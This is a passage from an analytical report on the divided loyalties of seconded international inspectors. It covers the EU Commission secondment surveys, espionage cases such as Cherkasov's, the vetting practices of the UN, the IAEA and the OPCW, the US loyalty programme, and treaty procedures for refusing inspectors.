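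The home agency's control over an inspector's next post depends on what it has promised. If national law guarantees a post at the same grade, the agency cannot easily punish an honest inspector by leaving them unemployed, though it can still withhold promotion or interesting work. An inspector with only an informal hope of return is more vulnerable to pressure. The agency may also control the next international post. The Soviet mission recommended Yakimetz for his second period at the UN and approved his extra year there, so a Soviet official who wanted to stay abroad had as much reason to please Moscow as one who wanted to go home.

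Whether an inspector's home agency can learn what the inspector did for it depends on the favour it wants. If an inspector hands over photographs of a plant, the agency knows whom to reward. A slanted finding is much harder to reward, because several inspectors contribute to a report, and one who promised to soften it can blame colleagues if the wording stays harsh. The argument from return is therefore a stronger warning about leaks than about biased reports. The warning about bias is stronger when an inspector works alone, because the agency can then tell who was responsible for a finding.

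An inspector's home government sometimes wants the same thing as the inspectorate. A government that depends on a treaty for its own safety, for example, may want an accurate report. But it may also want the inspected state's industrial or military secrets, so an inspector could report every violation correctly and still betray the inspectorate by passing those secrets home. Interests diverge most when the sending state is a rival of the inspected state, or an ally that would like a violation to go unnoticed.

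Inspectorates can make it harder for seconded inspectors to serve their own governments. They can restrict what each inspector knows, as the UNMOVIC plan did, and have several people check a finding. Hammarskjöld, in a passage that Schwebel quotes, advised against giving seconded officials assignments in which their status and nationality might embarrass them or the parties. Working for the organization may also change people's loyalties. Trondal (2007), a political scientist, surveyed and interviewed national officials lent to the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, and found that those who had come to see themselves as European officials did so partly because of their experience inside the Commission.

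### A survey of lent officials

The European Commission borrows so many officials, whom it calls seconded national experts, that researchers can study them statistically. Their home employers usually keep paying them, so most would count as loaned experts in the terms used for inspectorates. In 1970 an early critic, David Coombes, suspected that they were highly conscious of their nationality and acted as Trojan horses for their governments.

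*On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) tested that suspicion with a survey sent in early 2011 to all 1,098 seconded national experts then at the Commission, about 400 of whom replied. The paper first used theory to identify when such officials might lose their autonomy, then looked for those conditions among the respondents. It concluded that the officials were likely to be relatively independent of their governments in practice.

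This line of research measures divided loyalty through attachment and role perception. Attachment is how strongly officials feel tied to the Commission compared with their home institution, and role perception is whom they see themselves as serving at work. The two can differ, since an official may feel great affection for a home ministry and still think it wrong to represent it in Brussels.

In *National officials working for the commission display a surprising amount of independence* (2015), Trondal and colleagues found that seconded national officials were more attached to the Commission than the incentives would suggest. Attachment was particularly strong among officials who felt that the Commission treated them like its permanent staff. In *The Autonomy of National officials in the European Commission* (2015), the team listed other influences: the official's home institution and country,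 contacts, and preferences about what to do after the contract.

Officials' preferences about their next job are the survey's closest test of the argument from return. Their place on that list suggests that the next job is one of several influences. The finding on equal treatment is encouraging for an inspectorate, which cannot control officials' ambitions but can decide who attends meetings, who receives training and whose opinion counts. However, the direction of cause is uncertain, because officials who already like the Commission may be more inclined to feel that it treats them well.

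In another study, Trondal found that seconded officials behaved as members of their department, as experts and as Europeans, which he thought challenged the Trojan horse story. But Murdoch, Trondal and Geys found in *Representative bureaucracy* that officials from countries that favoured stronger national powers over European ones were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their home government. This supports the premise about diverging interests, because officials were more likely to identify with their home government when it wanted something different from the Commission.

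These results transfer poorly to inspectors who handle secrets. The officials surveyed came from states that belonged to a political union with shared courts, and most of their work concerned regulation. A state that lends an inspector to examine a rival's weapons or laboratories has far more to gain from the inspector's disloyalty. The survey also relied on self-reports, and almost two-thirds of those invited did not respond. An official who was passing documents to a ministry would have reason to report warm feelings for the Commission or to ignore the questionnaire.

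Averages are also the wrong measure when one person can do great damage. Even if 400 randomly chosen officials had all answered honestly and none had ever betrayed a secret, the true rate of betrayal could still be as high as about 0.75%, by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of people sampled. In an inspectorate of 100 people, that would be roughly one disloyal inspector. The survey is good evidence that secondment does not normally turn officials into agents of their governments, but it cannot show that an inspectorate is free of such agents.

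### Spies, witnesses and suspects

The historical record contains the rare and damaging acts that a survey would miss, mixed with accusations that nobody has proved.

The clearest proof that a government has used posts in an international secretariat as cover comes from a criminal trial. In 1978 an American jury convicted Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, two Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat, of espionage for trying to buy US Navy secrets from an officer who was working with the FBI. The following year the United States exchanged them for imprisoned Soviet dissidents. Neither man was an inspector, and the secrets were unrelated to their UN duties.

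The US Senate's intelligence committee made a much wider claim in a 1985 report on the Soviet presence in the Secretariat, citing an American intelligence estimate that about a quarter of the Soviet nationals there were intelligence officers. This is an official finding, but it came from the Soviet Union's main adversary, and outsiders could not check the evidence. Even if the estimate was right, about three-quarters of the Soviet staff were not intelligence officers, though some of them may have helped when asked. Nationality would have been a poor guide to the loyalty of Yakimetz, who was one of the Soviet staff in the same years and eventually renounced his government.

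Roger Richter, an American inspector, left the IAEA in June 1981, days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. He then told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in public testimony that the agency's safeguards could not be relied on to stop Iraq from making material for a bomb. The IAEA's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, replied that Richter had never inspected the reactor. Richter may have been acting as a citizen helping his own legislature, as a professional warning the world about a weak system, or both. His actions can be explained without a secret instruction, and an inspectorate that looked only for spies would not have anticipated them.

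The charges against two American inspectors in Iraq are less certain. In September 1991 David Kay's inspection team found documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and Iraqi troops held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days. Iraq accused Kay of working for the CIA. He did take a job with the agency in 2003, leading its search for weapons after the American invasion. This does not prove the earlier accusation, but it helps to explain why an inspected state worries about inspectors' later careers.

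Scott Ritter was a former US Marine intelligence officer when he joined UNSCOM, where governments lent and paid the professional staff. The FBI investigated whether he had passed secret information to Israel. Ritter said that UNSCOM had authorized his dealings with Israeli intelligence, and prosecutors never charged him over them. After resigning in August 1998, he accused his own government of using UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. The suspicion against Ritter concerned a third country, and the government that had lent him was among his accusers. The argument from return does not cover such a case, because it is only about the inspectorate and the sending state.

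The last example is the unarmed verification mission that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran in Kosovo from late 1998 to March 1999 to monitor a ceasefire. Its staff were largely seconded by governments. In March 2000 the *Sunday Times* reported, citing American intelligence sources, that CIA officers had served among the monitors and had given advice and training manuals to the Kosovo Liberation Army, which was fighting Serbian forces. If this is true, officers were deliberately placed in the mission to help one side of a conflict that it was supposed to observe neutrally. The report relied on sources whom readers could not question, so it deserves less weight than a conviction or sworn testimony.

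Nobody can estimate the rate of disloyalty from this list. Successful spies leave no public record, so the list omits the cases that matter most. It also omits thousands of inspectors who worked honestly, because honest work rarely makes news. American and Soviet cases are common partly because each side had the means and the motive to expose the other. Inspected states can also easily make accusations to discredit an inspection. The cases do show what kinds of betrayal are possible, and these are varied enough that no single safeguard will deal with them all.

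### Four sources of divided loyalty

An inspector may serve the sending state out of sympathy, ambition or fear, or because an intelligence service placed them for that purpose. These cases call for different remedies, but they can look alike from outside because the same document may reach the same ministry in each.

| Source | Why the official helps the sending state | What might reduce the risk | What would do little |
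|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Shares its aims or trusts its judgement | Equal treatment; colleagues who challenge assumptions | Paying the salary from another budget |
| Career incentive | Hopes for a better post at home | A guaranteed post at a fixed grade, or limits on return | Repeating the oath |
| Coercion | Fears harm to relatives or loss of a pension | A pension the state cannot touch; help for the family; a safe way to report threats | Limits on return |
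| Deliberate placement | Already works for an intelligence service | Checks before appointment; refusal of the candidate; narrow access to secrets | Equal treatment or a better career |

Attachment is probably the most common of the four sources and the hardest to condemn. Nearly everyone has some of it, and an official may act on it without noticing. The Commission survey is mainly relevant to this source. It suggests that organizations can build a competing attachment, although Murdoch and colleagues' result implies that this is harder with officials from states that dislike what the organization does.

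The argument from return is properly about career incentives. The two remedies in the table have opposite effects on the inspector's tie to the home service. A guaranteed post keeps the tie, which protects the inspector from punishment but leaves the hope of promotion in place, while a limit on return cuts it. An inspectorate should prefer the guarantee if it mainly fears retaliation against honest inspectors, and the limit if it mainly fears rewards for leaks.

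A government can coerce an inspector who wants nothing from the home agency and never intends to return, for example by threatening a parent's job or stopping a pension. Barring return might make matters worse by leaving the inspector with no livelihood except what the state can take away. The Court's reasoning in 1949 points towards making agents depend on the organization for protection, but an inspectorate can protect its own staff far better than it can protect their relatives in the sending state.

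The argument from return does not apply to a placed intelligence officer. Such an officer has no conflict between two employers, because he or she really works only for the home service, which will look after the officer's career whatever rules the inspectorate adopts. Friendly colleagues and fair treatment may occasionally change an officer's mind, but no inspectorate could rely on that. It would have to identify the officer before appointment or limit what any single inspector can take away. Identifying the officer depends heavily on information that the sending state holds and has strong reason to conceal.

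## Vetting and the limits of what international organizations can check

Governments try to keep foreign agents out of their own services by vetting people, which means checking their identity, history, finances and contacts before and during access to secrets. If satisfied, they grant a security clearance, a formal decision that the person may see classified information. An international organization can ask the same questions, but it has no police force, no intelligence service and no legal right to look into anyone's bank account.

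### A national clearance, step by step

The American procedure is a convenient example because the government publishes both its questionnaire and its criteria. An applicant for a sensitive post fills in Standard Form 86, which runs to more than a hundred pages and covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign friends, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. A deliberate lie on the form is a crime. Applicants also sign releases that let investigators collect records about them. Investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator then weighs the results against thirteen guidelines, the first of which concerns allegiance to the United States.

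| Step | What a government can do | What an international organization can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Compare documents and fingerprints with official registers | Look at the passport and other papers |
| Records | Search police, court and intelligence files | Ask the candidate for a police certificate; search public lists |
| Finances | Obtain credit, tax and bank records, by consent or legal power | Ask for a declaration; buy a credit report where one exists |
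| Foreign contacts | Compare the candidate's account with border and intelligence records | Ask the candidate; search public sources |
| Interviews | Question the candidate, neighbours, colleagues and former partners | Question the candidate and anyone else who agrees to talk |
| Repeat checks | Search police and credit records again during service | Ask staff to report changes |

An inspectorate could conduct the interviews almost as well as a government could, but it needs a state's help with the other steps. A passport proves that some office issued it, but the inspectorate cannot tell from it whether an impostor deceived that office.

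Criminal records are hard to verify, even though many countries issue certificates of good conduct. *Reference checks in United Nations system organizations* (Fall and Chulkov, 2013), an audit for the UN system's oversight body, the Joint Inspection Unit, reported that the Secretariat's personnel office considered it impossible to verify them. The office had no system for requesting certificates, and the information in them varied from country to country. The audit also cited a 2009 study by the accounting firm KPMG, which found that local conditions in many countries made the records themselves unreliable. Intelligence files would be more useful than police files for detecting a spy, but no intelligence service has to open them to an outside employer.

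An international organization can pay a private firm to do some of the vetting it cannot do itself. Fall and Chulkov found that the World Bank paid a private firm $1,000 to $10,000 per case, depending on the seniority of the post, to check identity, criminal records and employment references. The security check took four to six weeks. A private firm can also look for bankruptcies and bad debts, which matter because a person in financial trouble is easier to bribe. But it has no power to inspect bank accounts for bribes already paid.

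Foreign contacts matter most in judging an inspector's loyalty, but an inspectorate is least able to check them, because evidence of secret meetings with an intelligence officer usually comes from surveillance, intercepted messages or a defector. Foreign contacts are also harder for an inspectorate to define. A national agency can treat every other country as foreign, but inspectors work with colleagues from dozens of countries and have families in their home countries. The inspectorate would have to look for contacts that an inspector has hidden or cannot explain.

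Repeat checks are necessary because a government may recruit an honest inspector years after their appointment. American agencies used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances about every five years, and have been replacing this with continuous automated record checks. Even a state with all these powers can miss a spy. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

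### What the UN, the IAEA and the OPCW check

According to the UN's *OneHR Reference Verification Guidelines* (2021), the UN Secretariat first checks a candidate's name against the Security Council's sanctions list, INTERPOL's list of wanted persons, and ClearCheck, a database of people with records of sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment. Staff then verify the candidate's degrees and last ten years of employment, and ask at least three recent supervisors or other referees for their opinion.

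Candidates can start work before staff finish vetting them. Under the United Nations' *Negative reference verification results*, an office may issue a provisional clearance once it has verified the candidate's highest relevant degree and found nothing on the lists, but it must complete the remaining checks before it extends the appointment. The United Nations' *Provisional clearance* guidance bars offices from hiring anyone who fails the list checks or lacks the required qualifications, but lets them hire a person whose references are incomplete or unfavourable. The United Nations' *ClearCheck factsheet* (2026) explains that no single procedure for using the database fits all UN bodies, because their recruitment rules and legal frameworks vary.

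These checks can screen out frauds, fugitives and known abusers, as any employer needs to do. They reveal little about dual loyalty, because an intelligence officer with a real degree, good references and no criminal record would pass them all.

The UN uses the word "vetting" in a narrower sense, to mean screening candidates against the Secretariat's own records of past misconduct. It applies this screening to soldiers, police and other personnel whom governments provide, and relies on those governments for information about what these people did before they joined. The UN's *Policy on Human Rights Screening of UN Personnel* (2012) called for stronger screening by member states before deployment and for signed statements from the individuals. The policy concerns human rights violations rather than spying, but an organization checking a seconded inspector would face the same difficulty, because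 the sending state holds the relevant files.

Fall and Chulkov's audit is old, but it compares 26 UN organizations and shows that their checks fell far short of a security clearance. Security checks were marginal or absent in most of them. Those that existed were usually criminal record checks for guards, drivers and similar posts. Only the World Food Programme reported checking every candidate against the Security Council's list of people linked to Al-Qaida. Recruiters wrote to referees at free e-mail addresses supplied by candidates, without confirming who owned them. Internal investigations had already found candidates who gave false contact details.

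The audit also found that organizations often did the least checking on their most senior staff and on people with short contracts. The UN did only a basic screening of its top three ranks. Most organizations asked people on contracts of less than a year only for copies of their degrees. An inspectorate that brings in a weapons specialist for a single mission would be hiring on such a contract, perhaps for its most sensitive work.

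The auditors found that the IAEA checked the criminal records of all General Service staff, who do clerical and support work, at its Vienna headquarters and its laboratories. They listed no such checks for professional staff, who include inspectors. The agency was using a 1991 British Council publication to judge whether universities were genuine.

The IAEA may have tightened its practice since. According to its *Professional staff* page for applicants, appointment depends on verification of degrees and past employment, and the agency also checks references. A 2025 IAEA vacancy notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, stated that serious candidates "may be subject to reference and background checks". That wording does not specify what a background check includes or whether every inspector undergoes one. The agency has also been advising others on the subject. In January 2023 it was collecting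 member states' comments on draft guidance, *Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme in Nuclear Security* (2023).

The audit did not cover the OPCW. Its founding treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, requires inspectors to be citizens of member states and to meet the usual standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. The treaty's annex on confidentiality uses the word "clearance" to mean permission to see confidential information. The OPCW must notify a member state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. For inspectors, the notice of proposed designation meets this requirement. The annex also requires staff to sign secrecy agreements, but it does not specify which police records, databases or referees the OPCW must consult before granting clearance. A state that receives the notice has to judge the person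 from whatever it already knows.

### The Cherkasov case

Around 31 March 2022, a man with a Brazilian passport in the name of Victor Muller Ferreira left Brazil to begin an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court, which is separate from the UN, was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine. The Dutch authorities refused him entry and sent him back on the first flight. That June, the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD (2022), publicly identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The AIVD had warned the immigration service about him and informed the court.

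A Brazilian court convicted Cherkasov of fraud in July 2022. The accusation of spying comes from the Dutch statement and from an American criminal case that has not gone to trial. The fullest account is an FBI agent's affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov*. It gives only the prosecution's side, although the Russian consulate in São Paulo confirmed in writing that he was a Russian citizen named Cherkasov.

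According to the affidavit, Cherkasov's false identity began with a Brazilian birth certificate issued in October 2009. It named a real Brazilian woman as his mother. She died a few months later. Her death certificate listed no children, and a close relative told investigators that she had never had any. The hospital where he was supposedly born no longer exists. Cherkasov first entered Brazil on his Russian passport in June 2010, and by the end of September he had fraudulently obtained Brazilian identity documents. He later earned a master's degree in Washington, and from January 2020 he applied for jobs at the UN, the court, American companies and the US government.

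In a draft message from about 11 March 2022, which the FBI recovered from a thumb drive, he wrote that he had "Passed the security checks of ICC" and would work unpaid for six months as a junior analyst. The message is weak evidence of how thorough those checks were, because he was apparently writing to his handlers and had reason to make his progress sound good. But the court had accepted him, and he was on his way to start.

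Probably none of the UN's current checks would have stopped Cherkasov. His American degree was real, and the wanted lists would have contained nothing under his alias, Ferreira. A man who worked at the Russian consulate in Brazil had written him a reference for a university application, describing Ferreira as a former employee of the man's travel agency. Cherkasov had also befriended a woman whose work included authenticating signatures and documents, and boasted that she had helped him obtain papers without a national identity card. A recruiter who compared these papers would have found that they supported one another.

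The FBI and the Brazilian police found the weak points by interviewing the supposed mother's relative, searching border and bank records, and reading the messages on his devices. An old photograph on a Russian social network appeared with his real name, but the FBI found it through a Russian telephone number that had exchanged calls with his phone. Most of this happened after his arrest, and the AIVD has not explained how it identified him beforehand.

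An organization should decide whom to vet by what a person will be able to access, whatever their job title. Interns are not staff under the International Criminal Court's *Common Rules and Conditions governing the Internship and Visiting Professional Programme*, so an employer might check them less. But the AIVD expected this intern to have access to the building and its systems, where he could have copied material, recruited sources and perhaps influenced proceedings.

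The International Criminal Court now tells applicants for staff posts that they will go through a "Personnel Security Clearance". In a recent vacancy notice, it listed a criminal record check and verification of the candidate's personal history form among the steps. In 2026 it also advertised an internship in the office that does this work, helping with open-source research and risk assessments for vetting. This vetting goes further than the UN system's usual checks, but someone using a false identity with clean records could still pass the listed steps.

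In July 2026 Brazil authorized Cherkasov's expulsion without naming a destination. Diario de Pernambuco's *Brasil autoriza expulsão de russo acusado de espionagem pelos Estados Unidos* (2026) reported that he must first finish his sentence or obtain a judge's permission. The United States wants to try him for spying, while Russia wants him on drug charges that the FBI agent believes Russia invented to get him back.

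Cherkasov, whom no government had openly seconded to the court, needed a false identity because a known Russian official would have aroused suspicion. A seconded inspector can arrive under a real name, with a real career and a letter from a ministry, so even a perfect identity check would not reveal whether the inspector had secret orders.

### When the home state grants the clearance

NATO and the European Union handle large amounts of classified material, and both rely on national governments to vet the people who see it. At NATO, the security authority of a person's own country investigates the person and grants the clearance, under minimum standards that all the allies have accepted. Fall and Chulkov describe how EU recruiters asked the authorities of a candidate's country to screen the candidate and certify the level of secrets the candidate might see. Under more recent rules, the EU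 institution issues the final authorization itself, but only after the national authority has given its assurance.

Under this arrangement, the home state uses powers that the organization lacks. It can search its own police and tax records, interview neighbours in their own language and prosecute a candidate who lies. Its clearance would confirm that the inspector is the person named in the passport and has no obvious debts or criminal ties, and it might reveal that a third country has been trying to recruit them.

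The central weakness is that the state vouching for an inspector may also be giving that inspector secret tasks. A clearance certifies loyalty to the state that grants it, not to the inspectorate. If a government placed an intelligence officer among the inspectors, that officer would probably have legitimately earned one of the country's highest clearances.

The sending state may also use its clearance to control inspectors who are not spies. It can refuse to clear a national known for thinking independently, or withdraw clearance from one whose findings it dislikes. If the inspectorate's rules make access depend on that clearance, the inspector can no longer work, even though the inspectorate has found no fault. Moscow would have been very unlikely to certify Yakimetz as trustworthy after he broke with the Soviet government while working for the UN.

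Tavadian observes that an organization that depends on a state's seconded officials may be unable to refuse them without losing essential staff. The pressure to accept an official would be greatest if the vetting office had a vague doubt about the only available expert on a rare weapon.

NATO and the EU can tolerate the weakness because their members share most of the secrets and would all be harmed if a rival obtained them. A member government has little reason to certify a spy to steal from the others, though allies do sometimes spy on one another. Rival states in the same inspectorate lack this common interest.

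One compromised official can defeat a vetting system, even among allies. Herman Simm, who headed the security department of Estonia's defence ministry, oversaw the protection of NATO secrets in his country and the clearances of people who handled them. He was also working for Russian intelligence, and in 2009 an Estonian court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison for treason. Estonia's allies had all relied on the office he ran, although his government had not deceived them.

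### The American loyalty programme

Loyalty checks can themselves damage an international organization's independence, as happened when the United States vetted its nationals at the UN. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury were looking for communists among the American staff in New York. On 9 January 1953 President Truman signed Executive Order 10422, which set up loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to. The programme also covered other organizations in the UN system, and later that year President Eisenhower created a board to run it.

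The test was whether there was reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty to the United States government. Investigators could consider membership in organizations that the government regarded as subversive, and even sympathetic association with them. The board sent its conclusion as advice to the head of the international organization, who legally still made the decision.

The programme thus judged international officials by a loyalty that the UN did not require of them. An American might have served the UN faithfully for years while belonging to a party that Washington distrusted. An official who knows that a government board is judging his politics has reason to guess what it would like, even if it never instructs him. The International Civil Service Advisory Board wrote its standards of conduct in this atmosphere. Tavadian dates them to shortly after the start of the purge associated with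 Senator Joseph McCarthy.

Two of the most important cases arose in Paris at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Peter Duberg and David Leff, both American officials, refused to cooperate with the loyalty board. UNESCO's Director-General, Luther Evans, also an American, concluded that they lacked the integrity the staff rules required and did not renew their contracts. Both men complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organisation (ILO), which heard UNESCO's staff disputes.

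The tribunal ruled in their favour in 1955 and set aside Evans's decisions. In *Duberg*, it held that the integrity and loyalty the staff rules required concerned an official's conduct towards the organization. Refusing to take part in a national inquiry into one's political loyalty did not breach those rules. The Director-General also had to avoid associating himself with the policy of any one member state.

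An argument in the *Leff* judgement applies directly to inspectorates. In a passage Tavadian quotes, the tribunal asked what would happen if any of the organization's 72 member states accused one of its citizens of disloyalty. A Director-General who had helped one government would have to help them all, and would have to treat an official's resistance to any of them as grounds for losing confidence in that official. The tribunal thought this would leave all international officials insecure in matters of conscience. Readers who think the American inquiry was reasonable in 1953 can test that view by asking whether they would accept the same rule if the government they trust least used it.

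UNESCO's Executive Board challenged the tribunal's authority to decide these and two similar cases. In 1956 the International Court of Justice advised that the tribunal had that authority, so the judgements stood. The programme continued despite them, because an ILO tribunal can overrule the head of an organization but has no power over the government that sends the accusations.

David Ozonoff, a Boston physician seeking work with the World Health Organization (WHO), objected to the US loyalty check. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the programme violated the First Amendment's free speech guarantee. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion. The court accepted that the check affected Ozonoff's chances of being hired, although WHO would make the final decision, and it found the inquiry into beliefs and associations too broad.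 In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), a federal court in Pennsylvania also held the programme unconstitutional.

Neither line of cases forbids an inspectorate to vet people. The tribunal objected to an organization that enforced a member state's idea of loyalty, and the American judges objected to a sweeping political test for posts that might involve no secrets. A check would be easier to defend if it applied to all nationalities, covered only posts with sensitive access, and looked for secret employment or vulnerability to pressure rather than opinions. But the cases cast doubt on simply copying the NATO system. If an inspectorate makes clearance by the home government a condition of employment, that government has the same influence over its nationals that the loyalty board had, and keeps it throughout their service.

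### What an imperfect check achieves

A check that works fairly well can still give poor results when spies are rare. In a hypothetical example, 4 of 400 candidates for an inspectorate are agents of a government, and a check catches half of the agents but wrongly rejects 5% of the honest candidates.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Honest candidates | about 20 | about 376 | 396 |
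| Total | about 22 | about 378 | 400 |

The check rejects 2 agents and about 20 honest people, and misses 2 other agents, so about ten of every eleven people it rejects are innocent. The inspectorate should therefore avoid treating rejection as proof of disloyalty, and should never publish it as such.

The check still cuts the share of agents among the accepted candidates from 1% to about 0.5%. But if the inspectorate picks 100 of these 378 people at random, the chance that at least one is an agent is about 46%, compared with about 69% without the check. The inspectorate would therefore be wrong to let anyone work alone with secrets just because they had passed.

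A stricter check might catch 3 of the 4 agents but reject 20% of the honest candidates. It would stop one more agent but turn away about 59 more honest people. That could be worthwhile if 1,000 chemists applied for every post, but very harmful if only a few dozen people in the world understood the weapon.

A second, more thorough investigation of the 22 rejected candidates would reduce the injustice. If it cleared nine-tenths of the honest ones, only about 2 honest people would still be rejected. But it would not catch the 2 agents who passed the first check, so an inspectorate might also investigate some accepted candidates, chosen at random or because their posts give unusual access.

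The figure of one half is also generous for the checks that international organizations now use. A search for convictions and false degrees may catch many careless applicants, but it would catch far fewer people whom an intelligence service has trained and given a clean past.

### Discrimination by nationality

Some governments would rather exclude nationals of the states they fear than check candidates individually. In the same invented example, 40 of the 400 candidates might come from one state that had sent 3 of the 4 agents. If the inspectorate rejected all 40, it would stop 3 agents and 37 honest people. It would catch more agents than the original check did, but it would also reject nearly twice as many honest candidates and exclude a whole member state from the work.

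A state whose nationals were banned would have a good reason to call the inspectorate an instrument of its enemies. It could also get around the ban by recruiting a citizen of another country or by giving an officer a false foreign identity, as Cherkasov's handlers allegedly did. The AIVD pointed out that such identities give officers access to information that a Russian national could not reach. A ban on Russians would have kept honest Russian lawyers out of the court without excluding the man presenting himself as Ferreira.

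Some nationality rules are based on treaty membership rather than suspicion. The OPCW employs only citizens of member states, and the International Criminal Court has a moratorium on hiring staff from states outside its treaty. These rules give governments a reason to join and keep the work among citizens of states that have accepted the treaty obligations, but they do little for security. Cherkasov's false Brazilian papers satisfied the court's nationality condition because Brazil is a member.

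Vetting can also discriminate even when no rule mentions nationality. A candidate from a country with orderly registers can produce certificates within days, while a refugee or someone whose university burned down in a war may have no documents. The KPMG finding on criminal records implies that the same certificate can mean different things in different places. If a candidate has relatives living under a repressive government, a cautious adjudicator may count this against them because the government could threaten the family, even though the candidate has done nothing wrong.

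An inspectorate cannot ignore such a risk just because it affects some candidates more than others, but it can address the risk directly. It might help to move the family or give the inspector work that does not concern the home country. The inspectorate should ask the same questions of candidates from friendly and powerful states, whose governments also run intelligence services. Where records are missing, interviews with former colleagues can fill some of the gap, and the inspectorate should budget for the extra time rather than default to the candidate with more complete records.

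### Pooled and third-country vetting

Since the home state cannot be the only judge of a candidate, an inspectorate could ask other states to vet the candidate too. In third-country vetting, a government other than the home state's does the check. In pooled vetting, several governments search their own files, and an office at the inspectorate combines their findings.

The Cherkasov case is the best argument for the idea. Brazil held the registers that exposed the false account of his birth, American investigators had information about his university years and the payments, and Dutch intelligence recognized him in time. No single file contained all of this. A genuine Brazilian clearance might have relied on documents he had obtained by fraud, but a Dutch check stopped him.

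The state that hosts an inspectorate is the obvious third country to vet its inspectors, because it controls its own border and does not want foreign spies in its capital. But if its judgement were final, it could use visas to shape the staff of a supposedly neutral body. It would also be vetting people who might later inspect it. A panel of several states, including at least one rival of the sending state, would be harder for any one government to influence.

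Even when governments pool their vetting, a third country cannot question neighbours in the candidate's home town unless the home government allows it. An intelligence service will often refuse to explain a warning, because the explanation could expose an informant. The inspectorate then has to choose between trusting an accusation it cannot test and ignoring one that may be true. A rival government could exploit this by inventing doubts about the most capable inspectors. Inspected states may already have a right to refuse named inspectors, and a secret veto in the vetting office would give them and other governments another way to block inspectors without the political damage of an open refusal.

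The loyalty cases suggest how to limit the abuse. Each government could answer a short list of factual questions, such as whether the person has used another identity or worked for an intelligence service. A warning from one state would lead to an inquiry rather than automatic rejection. The head of the inspectorate would decide, the candidate would hear at least the substance of the objection, and a tribunal could review the decision in private. Some intelligence services would share less under these conditions. An inspectorate should accept that loss, because letting any government remove an inspector by private accusation would harm its independence more than many missed warnings would.

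The UN has some experience of sharing the simpler parts of vetting. Fall and Chulkov praised a unit in Brindisi, Italy, that checked the references of about 1,000 candidates a year for peacekeeping and political missions. By specializing, it had cut the average time from 32 days to 16. They suggested that it could serve the whole UN system for a fee. Several inspectorates could jointly finance such a unit and add investigators who speak the candidates' languages. It would still lack police powers, but it could properly conduct interviews, check references and do open-source research. It would need governments only for the checks that no one else can do.

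A shared unit would also collect information about inspectors that a hostile intelligence service would want, such as their debts, their affairs and their relatives' addresses. Fall and Chulkov noted that the database used in Brindisi had not been secure enough to prevent compromised entries. National governments have had worse breaches. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the background investigation records of 21.5 million people. An inspectorate would be wise to keep the vetting decision and destroy most of the supporting file, although its investigators would then have less to compare against when they repeat the check.

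## The inspected state's right to refuse an inspector

A government that must open its nuclear or chemical plants to foreigners will not want to rely entirely on other people's vetting. The agreements that the IAEA and the OPCW enforce therefore use designation, in which the inspectorate proposes named inspectors and the inspected state accepts or refuses them. The inspected state has the most to lose if a spy gets in. It can check the names against its own intelligence files and, unlike the sending state, has no reason to protect a spy. But a state that is breaking the agreement also has a reason to refuse capable inspectors.

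### The IAEA procedure

Most IAEA inspections take place under agreements based on a single model, INFCIRC/153. The Director General writes to the state with each candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. If it accepts, the Director General may designate the candidate as an inspector for that state. Silence does not count as acceptance under the model, so a state can delay a designation by not answering.

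The state may object to an inspector when the IAEA proposes them or at any later time, and the model agreement does not require it to give a reason. If it objects, the IAEA must propose someone else. The state also learns the inspectors' names when the IAEA announces a routine visit, a week ahead at most sites and as little as 24 hours ahead at the most sensitive. The text does not stop it from objecting to one of them in that interval.

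If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's governing body of member states, "with a view to appropriate action". The model does not specify how many refusals count as repeated or what the Board should do.

Many states have also accepted the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives the IAEA wider access. Under the protocol, if a state does not reject an inspector within three months, the IAEA may treat the inspector as designated. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

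### The chemical weapons procedure

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a tighter procedure, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The OPCW's secretariat sends every member state the same list of proposed inspectors, with their nationalities, ranks, qualifications and professional experience. Each state must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to object in writing. The secretariat treats anyone the state has not refused by then as designated. The state does not have to give a reason for a refusal.

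An inspector refused by a state cannot work on its territory or anywhere else under its control, but can still inspect other countries. If one state runs a plant on another's territory, both states must accept the inspectors.

A state may also object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state may not seek to remove anyone named on the team. This prevents it from delaying an inspection by objecting to the team at the last moment.

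The convention requires each state to accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to have people available and rotate them. If refusals leave too few, or otherwise hamper the secretariat's work, the Director-General must refer the problem to the Executive Council, a committee of member states. The last step is a political decision by governments, as it is at the IAEA.

### Other ways to keep an inspector out

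News reports often use "barred" or "expelled" for several different acts, some of which the agreements allow and others they do not.

| Act | What the state does | Position under the two procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal before designation | Rejects a candidate the inspectorate has proposed | Both allow it |
| Withdrawal of consent, or de-designation | Objects to an inspector it had accepted | Both allow it, but the chemical weapons rules delay its effect and protect a team already announced |
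| Denial of a visa | Accepts the inspector but withholds the entry papers | Both require the state to issue visas |
| Expulsion | Orders an inspector who is already in the country to leave | Neither provides for it |
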